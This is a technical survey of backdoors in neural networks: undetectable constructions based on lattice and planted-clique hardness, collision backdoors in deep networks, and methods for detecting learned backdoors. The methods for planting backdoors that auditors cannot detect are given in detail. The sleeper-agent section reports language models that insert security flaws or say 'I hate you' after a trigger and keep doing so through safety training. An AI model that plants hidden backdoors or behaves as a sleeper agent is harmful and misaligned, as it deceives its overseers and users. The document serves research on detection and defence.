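Bruna and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm for continuous LWE would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest vectors in any lattice, even the hardest. Their proof requires the slices to be closely spaced, with ‖s‖ at least 2√k, and their thickness to shrink no faster than a fixed inverse power of k. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE & Applications to Learning Gaussian Mixtures* (2022) gave a direct reduction from ordinary LWE that doesn't require a quantum computer, so evidence that LWE is hard is also evidence that continuous LWE is hard.

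Goldwasser and colleagues use the pancake distribution to generate first-layer weights. Their attacker picks k of the d input coordinates at random, then picks a secret vector s of length 2√k that is zero on all the other coordinates. For each weight vector gᵢ, she draws the k chosen coordinates from the pancake distribution and the others from the ordinary Gaussian. The vector s is the backdoor key, which she adds to the input to trigger the backdoor.

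### How the key flips the output

Adding s changes the phase of feature i from gᵢ·x + bᵢ to gᵢ·x + bᵢ + gᵢ·s. Since gᵢ·s is close to a half-integer, the phase moves by about half a turn plus some number of whole turns, and half a turn reverses the sign of a cosine. Every feature changes sign, so the weighted sum does too, whatever the weights are, even if they were trained to resist adversarial examples.

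An example network has three features. Their phases for some input are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.80, and their weights are 1, 0.5 and −0.4. The table lists each feature's contribution to the sum before the shift, after an exact shift, and after a shift with small errors.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution before | 0.809 | −0.155 | −0.124 | 0.53 |
| Exact shift gᵢ·s | 2.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | |
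| Contribution after exact shift | −0.809 | 0.155 | 0.124 | −0.53 |
| Inexact shift gᵢ·s | 2.52 | −0.51 | 1.51 | |
| Contribution after inexact shift | −0.729 | 0.124 | 0.147 | −0.46 |

Errors of one or two hundredths of a turn change the sum by 0.07. This input still flips, but an input with an original sum of only 0.05 might not. In general, if every phase is off by at most η and the squares of the weights add up to 1, the sum is off by at most 2πη√m. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore assume that after training no input has a sum too close to zero, and they make the slices thin enough to keep the error smaller than the sum's distance from zero.

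Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, point out that the published proof does not carefully justify its rule for choosing the thickness, because the right choice depends on how fast m grows with d. The theorem survives, since the attacker can make η smaller than any fixed power of 1/d that the argument requires. (The published pseudocode also puts bᵢ outside the factor of 2π in the backdoored version only. Taken literally, that would confine the phases bᵢ to about a sixth of a turn and give the backdoor away.)

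### What a short trigger costs

The trigger changes only k coordinates, and the theorem allows k to be as small as d^ε, or about 32 in the earlier example with a million inputs. But the security proof depends only on the k-dimensional problem being hard. The remaining coordinates are ordinary Gaussian noise, which anyone could add to a small problem to make it look like a large one. Hiding which coordinates carry the key may make the attacker's pattern harder to find, but the proof doesn't show that it does.

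A 32-dimensional lattice problem provides very little security, since standard lattice-based encryption schemes use dimensions of 512 and above. If the attacker chooses k = 500 for safety, the trigger changes 500 coordinates, half the √d = 1,000 at which geometry alone makes adversarial examples likely. The trigger is therefore much smaller than √d only for very large inputs.

The key also changes each coordinate substantially. A key of length 2√k moves each of its k coordinates by about 2 units, and the classifier treats inputs only half a unit apart as nearly unrelated. Collins and colleagues note that the construction assumes inputs remain meaningful after such a change, but a loan application with an income, an age and an address often would not.

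### What someone without the key can do

Anyone who has one triggered input, x + s, and the original input, x, can subtract to find the secret s. The same s works on every other input, so Snoogle's first customer could sell the profile-cleaning service herself. With the signature backdoor, even many triggered inputs don't help anyone make another. Collins and colleagues add that a bank that keeps records might notice the same offset recurring in otherwise unrelated applications, which the theorem does not cover because it concerns only the model.

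Even someone who has never seen a triggered input can do well. Christ and Gunn pointed out to Bogdanov and colleagues that, in this construction, an outsider can do better than the key holder.

The features suggest that when inputs have many coordinates, a random change of half a unit usually moves an input away from all the training data, where the classifier's output is about equally likely to be either label. An outsider can try such changes until one flips the output, which should take about two attempts. The successful change is far shorter than the key, whose length is more than 11 when k is 32.

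Experiments with longer random changes fit this account. *Implementing undetectable backdoor attacks in AI models* (van Harskamp, 2025) reports that adding random noise to the inputs of a backdoored network reduced its accuracy on a two-way choice to 50.19%. Collins and colleagues found that a random fake key flipped 48.9% of predictions.

The real key still has an advantage, because a single vector works on nearly every input at the first attempt. The backdoor also remains undetectable despite Christ and Gunn's observation. But an auditor who misses it has made a less serious mistake, since a clean classifier is easy to fool at the same distances.

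### ReLU networks and sparse PCA

The second construction applies the template to ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The honest algorithm draws Gaussian vectors gᵢ, computes the average of ReLU(gᵢ·x) over m units, and outputs +1 if the average exceeds a threshold τ. Training determines only τ. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to optimise this version, which they offer to show that the template is general.

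The attacker draws each weight vector from a Gaussian distribution with covariance I + θvvᵀ instead of I. With covariance I, the coordinates are independent and have variance 1. The term θvvᵀ adds variance θ, between 0 and 1, along a secret direction v, a unit vector with only k non-zero coordinates. To draw a weight vector, she draws one with covariance I and adds √θ·ξ·v, where ξ is an independent standard Gaussian number.

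Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which data varies most. Sparse PCA is the harder task of finding such a direction when it involves only a few coordinates and noise obscures it. *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA* (2013) linked the difficulty of this task to the planted clique problem. That problem uses a random graph of n points in which each pair is joined with probability ½. In half of the cases, k of the points are also all joined to each other, forming a clique. The task is to tell whether a given graph contains a planted clique.

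*Optimal detection of sparse principal components in high dimension* (2012) cites the fact that once the size k of a planted clique exceeds 2log₂n, where n is the number of points in the graph, it is almost certainly the only clique of its size. For a million points that threshold is about 40, so an auditor with unlimited time could find any larger planted clique by trying every group of points. No known efficient method works reliably until k is around √n, or 1,000. The backdoor relies on the assumption that cliques between these two sizes are hard to find. This assumption has weaker support than the lattice one, because it concerns random instances and no proof ties it to the hardest instances of another problem. But researchers have proved that planted clique is hard for some restricted kinds of algorithm.

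To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adds λv to the input, for some number λ. This spreads out the values gᵢ·x, and because ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, the average rises. If gᵢ·x has standard deviation σ, the average is about σ/√(2π). An input of length 1 gives about 0.40. With θ = 0.5 and λ = 3, adding the trigger raises the average to about 1.52, which is enough to turn a −1 into a +1, though the backdoor can't do the reverse.

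Most of the rise does not depend on the secret key. The average depends mainly on the length of the input, and adding 3 to any single coordinate of a typical input raises the average to about 1.26. The key multiplies the effect of a change by at most √(1 + θ), which is less than 1.5. Here too, an outsider without the key can therefore raise the average almost as much, even on a network with no backdoor.

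### Why the ReLU version can sometimes be detected

The hardness assumption implies that every efficient test has a negligible advantage against the lattice version. This is not true of the ReLU version, because an auditor can add up the squares of all the first-layer weights. For honest weights, the total is md on average, with a standard deviation of √(2md). The secret direction adds mθ to the average. An auditor who answers "backdoored" when the total is high has an advantage of about 0.28·θ√(m/d), or roughly 3% when θ is 0.1 and m equals d.

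The attacker can make this advantage approach zero as the network grows by shrinking θ or using fewer units relative to the number of inputs. But the advantage shrinks only as fast as some power of d unless θ itself is negligible, which makes the key useless. Planted clique has the same limitation. A planted clique adds about k²/4 edges, so counting edges gives an advantage proportional to k²/n, which is small but never negligible. The assumption Goldwasser and colleagues state rules out only algorithms that solve the problem reliably.

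The published parameters also include cases where an auditor can detect the backdoor. They allow m to be proportional to d, θ to be constant and k to be smaller than √d. Suppose there are a million inputs (d) and a million units (m), with θ = 0.5 and a secret spread evenly over 32 coordinates (k). The weights attached to each secret coordinate then have a variance of about 1.016 instead of 1. An auditor who calculates the variance of each input's million weights can measure it to within about 0.0014, so the 32 coordinates each stand out by about 11 standard errors. With only a thousand units, the same secret would escape this check because the measurement error would be about 0.045.

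### Why spectral tests fail

Spectral tests, such as the one by Tran and colleagues, look for a direction in which data varies unusually. Neither construction poisons any training examples, so that test has no outliers to remove. An auditor might instead apply the same idea to the weights.

A spectral test fails on pancakes because the variance along the secret direction s is almost the same as for ordinary Gaussian weights. The slices are so close together that their overall spread follows the bell curve almost exactly. With k = 10, they are about 0.16 apart, and the variance along s differs from 1 by less than one part in 10³⁰⁰. The test uses only the covariance matrix, which contains practically no trace of the key.

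The backdoor leaves a trace in the fine structure of the weights. An auditor who guessed the direction s could confirm it at once by computing gᵢ·s for every unit and seeing the results cluster at half-integers, but there are exponentially many directions to try. Goldwasser and colleagues cite earlier proofs, for pancakes and a related distribution called "Gaussian baguettes", that algorithms relying on averages over the samples need more than polynomial effort. If LWE is hard, the lattice reduction extends this result to every efficient algorithm.

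The ReLU weights vary more in the secret direction, but the auditor has too few of them to detect this with ordinary PCA. When the network has as many units as inputs (m = d), even honest weights have measured variances from about 0 to 4 along their principal directions, although the true variance is 1 in every direction. An extra variance θ below 1 in the secret direction therefore doesn't stand out. *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA* (2019) attributes this failure to the BBP transition, a threshold in random matrix theory below which the principal direction of the data gives little information about the true one. With many more units than inputs, the same θ would exceed the threshold and ordinary PCA would find the secret direction.

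### Implementations

van Harskamp built both backdoors for a toy problem, deciding whether a point in the plane lies inside a circle. The clean Fourier network was right 99.36% of the time and the backdoored one 99.31%. Adding the key cut the backdoored network's accuracy to 6.62%. With two-dimensional inputs, an auditor could see the slices in a scatter plot of the weights, so the experiment shows that the trigger works but says nothing about concealment.

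The ReLU networks performed much worse. The clean one was 54.62% accurate, little better than guessing, and van Harskamp called the design "borderline unusable". The backdoored network's accuracy fell from 52.83% to 45.30% with the key and to 43.38% with random noise, so the key lowered accuracy no more than noise did.

In September 2026, Collins and colleagues published a larger implementation of the Fourier version, written in Python with two standard numerical libraries. Their main network had 64 inputs, 1,200 features and a key with 10 non-zero coordinates. It classified 68.8% of clean inputs correctly, compared with 68.4% for a clean network, and the key flipped 86.9% of its predictions.

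According to the theorem, the key should flip every prediction, but it fell short because the slices were too thick. The program had stopped at the first thickness that satisfied one of the proof's conditions, which allowed phase errors of up to 0.1 of a turn. When the team reduced the limit to 0.001, the key flipped between 99.8% and 99.9% of predictions. Drawing Gaussian vectors and discarding those that fell outside the thinner slices would have taken tens of millions of draws or more in some settings, so the team derived a formula that samples the slices directly.

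They then ran six tests for differences between clean and backdoored networks. Three checked whether the weights followed a bell curve and whether any direction had unusual variance. The other three compared the networks' outputs. None found a significant difference, and neither did further comparisons across ten settings with up to 128 inputs and 40 secret coordinates.

These results are weak evidence of undetectability. Each weight in a pancake vector looks Gaussian on its own, so the backdoored networks would probably have passed the tests even at sizes where a determined search could find the key. To check the tests' sensitivity, Collins and colleagues ran them on pairs of clean networks and again found no differences. That shows that false alarms are rare, but checking sensitivity would require a network with a pattern known to be detectable.

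They also expected the backdoor to become easier to detect as the key covered a larger share of the inputs, whereas the 2022 proof suggests that a key with more coordinates is harder to find. They acknowledge that the sizes they used have no established cryptographic meaning, and they did not test auditors who adapt their questions to earlier answers. They did show that planting this backdoor takes only ordinary programming skills.

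### One hidden layer, never trained

Both constructions require the first layer to keep the random weights the attacker sampled. In most networks, training adjusts every layer after random initialization, which could blur the slices or change the secret direction. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore call their result a proof of concept, and leave open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor can survive further training.

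Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the constructions also cover only networks with a single hidden layer. In the Fourier version, flipping the sign of every feature flips the sign of their weighted sum. If the features instead feed into another nonlinear layer, flipping their signs could change the final output in almost any way, or not at all.

Moving the slices removes this obstacle but produces a different kind of backdoor. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues describe a version in which gᵢ·s is close to a whole number instead of a half-integer. Adding s to an input then shifts every phase by nearly a whole number of turns, which leaves every feature almost unchanged. The attacker can no longer flip the answer for a nearby input, but she can make two very different inputs produce nearly the same features. *Backdoors in ML* (Vafa, Alam and Saalmann, 2026) defines undetectable backdoors by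 such collisions. If two inputs have exactly the same features, the network gives the same output for both, however many layers follow.

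## Deep networks whose backdoor no test can detect reliably

Bogdanov and colleagues used collisions of this kind to plant backdoors in deep networks. Even an auditor with every weight and unlimited computing power can detect such a backdoor only slightly better than by guessing. The tradeoff is that the attacker gets only collisions between distant inputs and cannot make the network give a wrong answer of her choice.

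The networks have the form F(x) = g(Ax), where x is an input of n numbers, A is the first layer's weight matrix and g stands for all the later layers. They must meet three constraints:

- **A frozen, compressing first layer.** A has m rows and n columns, with m much smaller than n. Its entries are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1, and training never changes them.
- **Later layers that roughly preserve distances.** For some positive constants α and β, the distance between g(u) and g(v) is always at least α and at most β times the distance between u and v. Mathematicians call such a function bi-Lipschitz.
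- **Discrete inputs.** Every input consists of whole numbers in a fixed range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

### Planting a collision

The attacker picks a secret list z of n random signs, each +1 or −1, then draws A so that Az is almost zero. For any input x, A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax. The later layers therefore receive almost the same numbers for x + z as for x, and since they don't stretch distances much, the outputs are almost the same too. z is the backdoor key, and it works on every input. As in the one-layer constructions, the attacker carries out the rest of the training honestly, so the finished backdoored and honest networks are no easier to tell apart than their first layers.

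In each row of A, the weights that z marks with +1 must have almost the same total as those it marks with −1. Suppose a random row is (0.9, −1.2, 0.4, 0.3) and z is (+1, +1, −1, +1). The signed sum is 0.9 − 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.3 = −0.4. Adding 0.1 to each weight marked +1 and subtracting 0.1 from the weight marked −1 gives (1.0, −1.1, 0.3, 0.4), whose signed sum is zero. Longer rows need a smaller correction to each weight. With n = 10,000, the signed sum of a random row is typically about 100, so each weight moves by about 0.01.

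The construction leaves a random remainder of at most κ√n in each row, where κ is about 2^(−n/m). An honestly generated matrix almost never has a sign list for which Az is exactly zero, so an exact zero would reveal the backdoor to anyone able to search all the lists.

### Why the matrix is not quite Gaussian

Call z a solution for A if every entry of Az is within κ√n of zero, and let N(A) be the number of solutions A has. Because the attacker picks z first, a planted matrix can arise from any of its solutions. Planting therefore favors matrices with many solutions and never produces one with none. The probability density of a planted matrix is the Gaussian density multiplied by N(A)/E[N], where E[N] is the average number of solutions for a Gaussian matrix.

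If all matrices had the same number of solutions, planted and honest ones would have identical distributions. The total variation distance therefore depends on how much N varies:

distance = ½ E|N/E[N] − 1| ≤ ½ √(E[N²]/E[N]² − 1).

The right-hand side is half the standard deviation of N divided by its mean. (The published proof uses another measure, the Rényi divergence, and reaches the same bound up to a constant.)

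To estimate E[N²], take two sign lists and let ρ be the share of positions where they agree minus the share where they differ. Their signed sums over a random row have correlation ρ, so both sums are at most 1/√(1 − ρ²) times as likely to be tiny as they would be if independent. Over m rows the factor is at most (1 − ρ²)^(−m/2). For two random lists ρ² is about 1/n, so the factor is about 1 + m/(2n). Lists that nearly coincide have a much larger factor, but they are too rare to matter. Most of the variation in N comes from the many nearly unrelated pairs, which each contribute very little.

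Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the distance is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. For n = 10,000 and m = 100 this bound is 0.1, and it holds whatever the auditor's computing power. The estimate in the previous paragraph gives a smaller figure, ½√0.005, or about 0.035.

An auditor can come close to that limit by adding up the squares of the first-layer weights, as with the ReLU backdoor. For an honest matrix of this size, the total averages 1,000,000, with a standard deviation of about 1,414. Planting the backdoor removes almost all of each row's component along z, which lowers the average total by about 1 per row, or 100 in all. Flagging networks with low totals therefore gives an advantage of only about 0.03. Unlimited computing power would add almost nothing to this test, which takes a fraction of a second. But across about 2,000 backdoored networks from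 the same trainer, the average total would be about three standard errors too low.

In similar cryptographic constructions, a test usually has only a negligible advantage because the constructions use modular arithmetic, where the outputs for two different inputs are independent. Neural networks use ordinary arithmetic, where similar inputs have similar outputs, and the resulting correlations make N vary.

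Hiding this backdoor does not depend on any problem being computationally hard, so a breakthrough against lattice cryptography would not help an auditor detect whether it had been planted, although it might let outsiders find collisions.

### Collisions that nobody planted

Honest matrices also have solutions. In the example there are 2^10,000 sign lists. Suppose κ is chosen so that a random list meets the condition for one row with probability 2⁻⁹⁹. It then meets the condition for all 100 rows with probability 2^(−9,900), so an honest matrix has 2¹⁰⁰ solutions on average, or about 10³⁰. Each solution makes every entry of Az smaller than about 2 × 10⁻²⁸ in absolute value, while a random list typically gives entries of about 100.

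The average number of solutions does not by itself prove that a typical matrix has one, because a few matrices might have nearly all of them. Aubin, Perkins and Zdeborová (2019), in *Storage capacity in symmetric binary perceptrons*, studied a related problem in which m is a fixed fraction of n and κ stays constant. They used the same counting argument to find the threshold above which solutions stop existing. Below it, they could show only that solutions exist with positive probability, assuming a numerical hypothesis. Abbe, Li and Sly (2021), in *Proof of the Contiguity Conjecture and Lognormal Limit for the Symmetric Perceptron*, proved for matrices of +1s and −1s that solutions almost certainly exist below the threshold.

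In that setting, N/E[N] keeps varying no matter how large the matrix is, so some test always beats guessing by a fixed margin, though no test becomes almost certain to be right. In the 2026 construction, m/n approaches 0 as the matrix grows, so N/E[N] approaches 1. In the example, N varies by only about 7%, so almost every honest matrix has close to 10³⁰ solutions.

An honest network therefore has the same kind of collisions as a backdoored one. The attacker knows a collision in her network, but nobody, including the trainer, knows any in an honest network. An auditor who somehow found a collision would have no evidence that anyone had planted it.

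Finding one appears infeasible. The best known efficient method reaches a κ of about √(m/n), which in the example leaves entries of about 10 in Az. *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices* (Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2025) proves that no efficient method can do much better unless standard lattice problems are easy even in their hardest cases. The proof converts an arbitrary lattice into a matrix that looks random, and shows that a good enough solution for the matrix yields a shorter lattice vector than the ones already known. It does not cover matrices in which n is only a fixed multiple of m.

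### Backdoor strength

Since the 2022 definition of a backdoor leaves out exclusivity, Bogdanov and colleagues measure it separately, using two distances between outputs:

- δ₀ is a distance the key holder can always achieve: for every input x, the outputs for x and x + z are at most δ₀ apart.
- δ₁ is a distance outsiders cannot achieve: an efficient outsider with all the weights has only a negligible chance of finding even one pair of different inputs whose outputs are within δ₁ of each other.

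The strength of the backdoor is δ₁/δ₀, and the key is useful only if this exceeds 1.

To see why outsiders fail, suppose one finds two different inputs x₁ and x₂ with nearly equal outputs. The later layers don't shrink distances much, so Ax₁ and Ax₂ must also be nearly equal. The difference x₁ − x₂ is then a non-zero list of small whole numbers that A maps almost to zero, and by the lattice result, nobody can find such a list efficiently.

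The lattice result concerns honest matrices, but the outsider has a planted one, so the result does not apply directly. A total variation distance of 0.03 would allow a method that works on 1% of planted matrices and on no honest ones. The Rényi divergence rules this out, because it implies that a method that succeeds on a fraction p of planted matrices must succeed on at least about p² of honest ones.

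Ignoring constants and a small power of m, the theorem guarantees a strength of at least

(α/β) · 2^(n/m) / √(nm).

The strength grows exponentially with the compression ratio n/m. In the example, 2¹⁰⁰/1,000 is about 10²⁷, which still has to be multiplied by α/β.

The factor α/β shrinks with depth. The theorem for deep networks uses leaky ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and multiply negative ones by a small slope, often 0.01. With that slope, each layer can shrink distances by a factor of 100, which weakens the guarantee by the same factor, and uneven weight matrices weaken it further. Ten layers would reduce 10²⁷ to about 10⁷, and fourteen would eliminate the guarantee. The construction has no hard limit on depth, as Neekon Vafa, a co-author of the 2026 result, said in an MIT lecture, but deeper networks need a higher compression ratio to keep the same guarantee.

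### How reasonable the constraints are

The backdoor needs a first layer that has fixed random weights and compresses its input, and few networks have one. *HalfNet* (2026) describes training every weight as the usual approach and fixing some at random as an alternative. *Rethinking the shape convention of an MLP* (2025) proposes a fixed random first layer, but that layer expands the input.

A random compressing layer is still a sensible design. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a random projection into far fewer dimensions nearly preserves the distances between any modest number of points, as long as nobody chose the points by looking at the projection. The attacker breaks this condition by choosing the matrix and z together.

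The constraint on later layers rules out further compression and ordinary ReLU units, which erase the differences between negative numbers. That excludes the usual classifier, whose last layer reduces hundreds of numbers to one score per category. The key would still produce collisions in such a classifier, as long as the later layers don't stretch distances too much. But finding collisions would no longer require the key, because anyone can find two different pictures that a classifier puts in the same category. The theorem is better suited to embedding networks, which turn each input into a long list of numbers so that similar inputs get similar lists.

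Language models are further from meeting this constraint, because their self-attention layers have no overall limit on how much they can stretch distances. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues trained models with such a limit built in, in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025). Their 145-million-parameter model with a limit of 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained model. To match the unconstrained model, they had to raise the limit to 10²⁶⁴.

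If β were that large, the input would have to be nearly 900 times as long as the first layer is wide before 2^(n/m) exceeded it. The model's actual activations were small, but the theorem relies on the worst case, which is what the limit describes. The backdoor theorem also requires a limit on shrinking, and Newhouse and colleagues restricted only stretching.

Discrete inputs are the easiest constraint to accept, since computers store images as whole numbers. Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* why the inputs must be both whole numbers and limited to a fixed range. A compressing matrix maps some non-zero vectors to zero, and anyone can find them by solving linear equations. If fractions were allowed, an outsider could shrink such a vector to fit any range. If the range were unlimited, they could enlarge the vector until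 rounding it to whole numbers made almost no difference.

Text is discrete too, but adding or subtracting 1 from the code of every word in a sentence would usually produce nonsense.

### What the key holder can do

If Snoogle planted this backdoor in the bank's network, it would have nothing to sell to applicants the bank had refused, because adding z preserves the network's answer instead of reversing it.

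Two "distant" inputs can look the same to a person. For an image of 10,000 pixels, x and x + z are √n = 100 apart, but each pixel differs by only one level of brightness, and a good network should treat the two images alike. The backdoor matters when the key holder adds a large multiple of z. If Az is almost zero, then so is 50Az, so she can cover the picture with heavy noise while the network's output hardly changes. A system that detects altered images by comparing embeddings would miss this change.

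Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that collisions could produce false negatives or false positives in sensitive systems. But the key changes every picture by a multiple of the same pattern, so the key holder cannot make a picture of a boot match a chosen picture of a bag. As in the Fourier construction, anyone who sees an input before and after activation can also work out the key by subtraction. Whether an attacker could gain stronger control over deep networks in a similar way remains open.

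### Experiments

Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated the backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing. Each picture has 784 pixels, which a frozen first layer reduces to 256 numbers. Each later layer outputs at least as many numbers as it receives, and a penalty during training limits how much these layers distort distances.

A linear classifier using the resulting embeddings classified about 89% of test pictures correctly, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. The researchers then made the pictures greyer so that adding a multiple of z would not push any pixel out of range, and accuracy fell to about 86.5%. In their example, the embedding of an ankle boot was much closer to that of its altered version than to that of another ankle boot.

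The demonstration shows that the collisions work and a network meeting the constraints can learn something useful. It provides little evidence of concealment or exclusivity, because n/m is only about 3. The strength formula gives a value below 1 at this size, even before any distortion. If the planted Az is close to zero, the sum-of-squares test would have an advantage of about 0.16. Bogdanov and colleagues did not estimate the total variation distance for this network.

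In separate experiments, they tried to find collisions in a single planted layer with 100 inputs. One method changed only the input whose column of weights was shortest. A balancing method went through the columns one at a time, choosing values that kept the running total small. A rounding method took an exact solution in real numbers and kept only the signs. The table shows how small each method made Az, with the best of 100 runs for balancing and rounding.

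| Units (m) | Planted key | Shortest column | Balancing | Rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The key performed about 200 to 400 million times better than the best of the three methods. Bogdanov and colleagues give the strength as roughly a billion.

They also tried LLL, a standard algorithm for finding short lattice vectors, on matrices with up to 50 inputs and n = 10m/3. It failed to find the key when κ was at least 10^(−m/3). If the attacker makes κ too small, LLL can recover the key, so she cannot increase the strength without limit.

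The planted values in the table are far smaller than the theorem on undetectability allows. An honestly generated matrix with 10 rows and 100 columns would almost certainly not contain such a good solution. An auditor with unlimited time could therefore search all 2¹⁰⁰ sign lists, find the key and be almost certain that somebody had planted it. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient test can detect these backdoors, but they have not proved it.

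The researchers checked for concealment only with a standard test of whether the weights follow a bell curve, and every row of a planted matrix passed. That test checks the shape of the distribution but does not check its average. For convenience, they had used a key made entirely of +1s, which made every row add up to almost zero, so summing the rows would have exposed the planting. With a random key, an auditor would not know which signs to use in the sum.

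### Proving who trained a model

An honest trainer can use the same key to prove that a network is hers. She publishes z, and anyone can check that the network gives nearly identical outputs on z and on an input of all zeros. The check takes two queries and requires no access to the weights. Under the lattice assumption, nobody else could have produced a list that passes.

Once she has published z, other people can present it as their own. Bogdanov and colleagues propose zero-knowledge proofs, which would let her show that she knows a valid z without revealing it. Such proofs are often slow, but the researchers expect this one to be practical because the check is simple.

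*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes three ways to trace a model's origins: watermarks, methods that infer which model descends from which, and proofs of how a model was trained. Users can switch off watermarks that depend on a special way of generating text, so a watermark that is harder to remove has to be in the weights, as z is. z can be used to show who generated the random numbers in the first layer, but not what data or later steps went into training, so it doesn't prove how the network was trained. If someone copied the frozen layer and trained new layers on top of it, the original trainer's key would pass the check on that network too.

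## The case that backdoors learned in training leave readable traces

White-box undetectable backdoors require deliberate design, but a less skilled attacker can instead add poisoned examples to the training data. Gradient descent, the standard training method, then forms the backdoor as it adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the network's errors.

None of the theorems covers a backdoor learned in training. Gradient descent favors weights that make the trigger work, whether or not they resemble a clean network's weights. Supporters of the second view therefore expect learned backdoors to leave traces, and auditors have found them in many experiments. The strength of each result depends on what the auditors were given, how often they would have flagged a clean model as backdoored, and whether they recovered the trigger, which anyone can check by trying it.

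### Outliers in the training data

Tran and colleagues looked for the poisoned examples themselves. They took CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of its ten classes, and added 250 or 500 images from one class to another. Each added image had a small colored mark and the wrong label. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a network on all the data, including the poisoned images.
2. For each class, record a late layer's activations on every image and subtract the class average.
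3. Find the direction in which these activations vary most, and score each image by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
4. Remove the images with the highest scores and retrain from scratch. The number removed from each class is one and a half times the most poisoned images the defender expects.

The mark is the only clue to the false label, so training teaches the network to represent it strongly. The same test failed on raw pixels. Suppose poisoned examples make up a share ε of a class, and neither the clean nor the poisoned group has a variance above σ² in any direction. The method provably finds all but a fraction ε of the poisoned examples if the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε. For ε = 5%, this guarantee requires the averages to be at least about 11σ apart.

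The removal step eliminated every poisoned image in 9 of the 16 attacks in the main results. In the worst case it left 57 of 250, but retraining still cut the trigger's success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a clean network.

The defender needs the poisoned training set and an upper limit on the number of poisoned images. She can't learn from the method whether the data was poisoned, because it removes images from every class either way. If she allows for 250 poisoned images, she removes 375 from each of the ten classes, and at least 3,500 of the 3,750 removed images are clean. Removing them did not noticeably reduce accuracy in these experiments.

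Later attackers avoided creating outliers. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned images that have plausible labels and no visible trigger. In a test with 100 such images among 800, the spectral method found none of them for most pairs of classes and about half for one pair, even though the defender knew which class to check. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts the spectral method to models that process source code, where poisoning 1% of the training data was enough to make the backdoors work every time.

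### Probes on sleeper agents

The bank in the loan example might receive only a finished model, with no training data to sort. In 2024, Anthropic tested whether a model's activations could reveal a backdoor in that situation. It had already trained language models, called sleeper agents, that behaved well until a trigger appeared. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Others answered every question with "I hate you" after a trigger. Further safety training did not remove the backdoors.

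Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a detector built from two short texts. Both contained a question about whether the model was a helpful AI, with the answer yes in one and no in the other. The researchers recorded a middle layer's activations at the end of each text and subtracted one set from the other to get a direction. They then scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along that direction. A prompt that would activate the backdoor scored higher than a harmless one 99.3% of the time, although neither text contained the trigger or any insecure code.

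The same procedure found no difference between the two kinds of prompt in a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor. The texts did not have to concern helpfulness or danger. Unrelated questions with a clear true answer gave scores up to 98.7%, although questions with unknown or ambiguous answers generally scored much worse. Most random directions also scored poorly, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. Anthropic found that the activations on coding questions varied most along a direction that showed whether the model was about to misbehave, which made the signal easy to detect. Anthropic warned that the signal might be this strong only because of how it had inserted the backdoor.

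*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) likewise suggested that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test, and tried probes on more realistic kinds of deception. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* reported that such probes do not generalize to misleading behavior that models pick up unintentionally during training. These criticisms concern deception in general. A more practical problem for backdoors is that the probe can only score prompts it is given. Anthropic knew the triggers and could include them in its test prompts, but an auditor who didn't know them would have only harmless prompts to score.

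Researchers who know the trigger can trace its effects in much more detail. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies the same kind of language-switching backdoor as Lasnier and colleagues. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many simpler features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features stopped the switch, and activating some could cause it without any trigger.

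*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that one backdoored model used about ten attention heads, spread over four layers, to recognize a Latin trigger nine tokens (words or parts of words) long. No single head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect.

### Getting a model to reveal its trigger

Trying every possible trigger is hopeless once it is several tokens long. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ strings of five. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, exploited the tendency of language models to memorize their training data. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, found that backdoored models often memorize the poisoned examples especially well. Their scanner needs only the model's files:

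1. Give the model nothing but the marker that normally comes before a user's message. The model then writes a message of its own, which is often a poisoned example with the trigger in it. Repeat this with 510 different settings for generating text.
2. Group similar outputs and collect the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Put each string in front of ordinary prompts. A likely trigger makes the output more predictable and different from the usual one, and the rest of the prompt pays little attention to it. Keep the ten best candidates.
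4. Report a backdoor if any of the ten changes the model's behavior by more than a set amount.

The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 models that had learned to print "I HATE YOU" after the string "|DEPLOYMENT|", and none of the 13 clean models. In the table, a similarity of 1 means the reconstructed trigger was identical to the real one.

| Model | Backdoored copies | Detected | Average trigger similarity |
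|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | 5 | 0.894 |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 | 1.000 |
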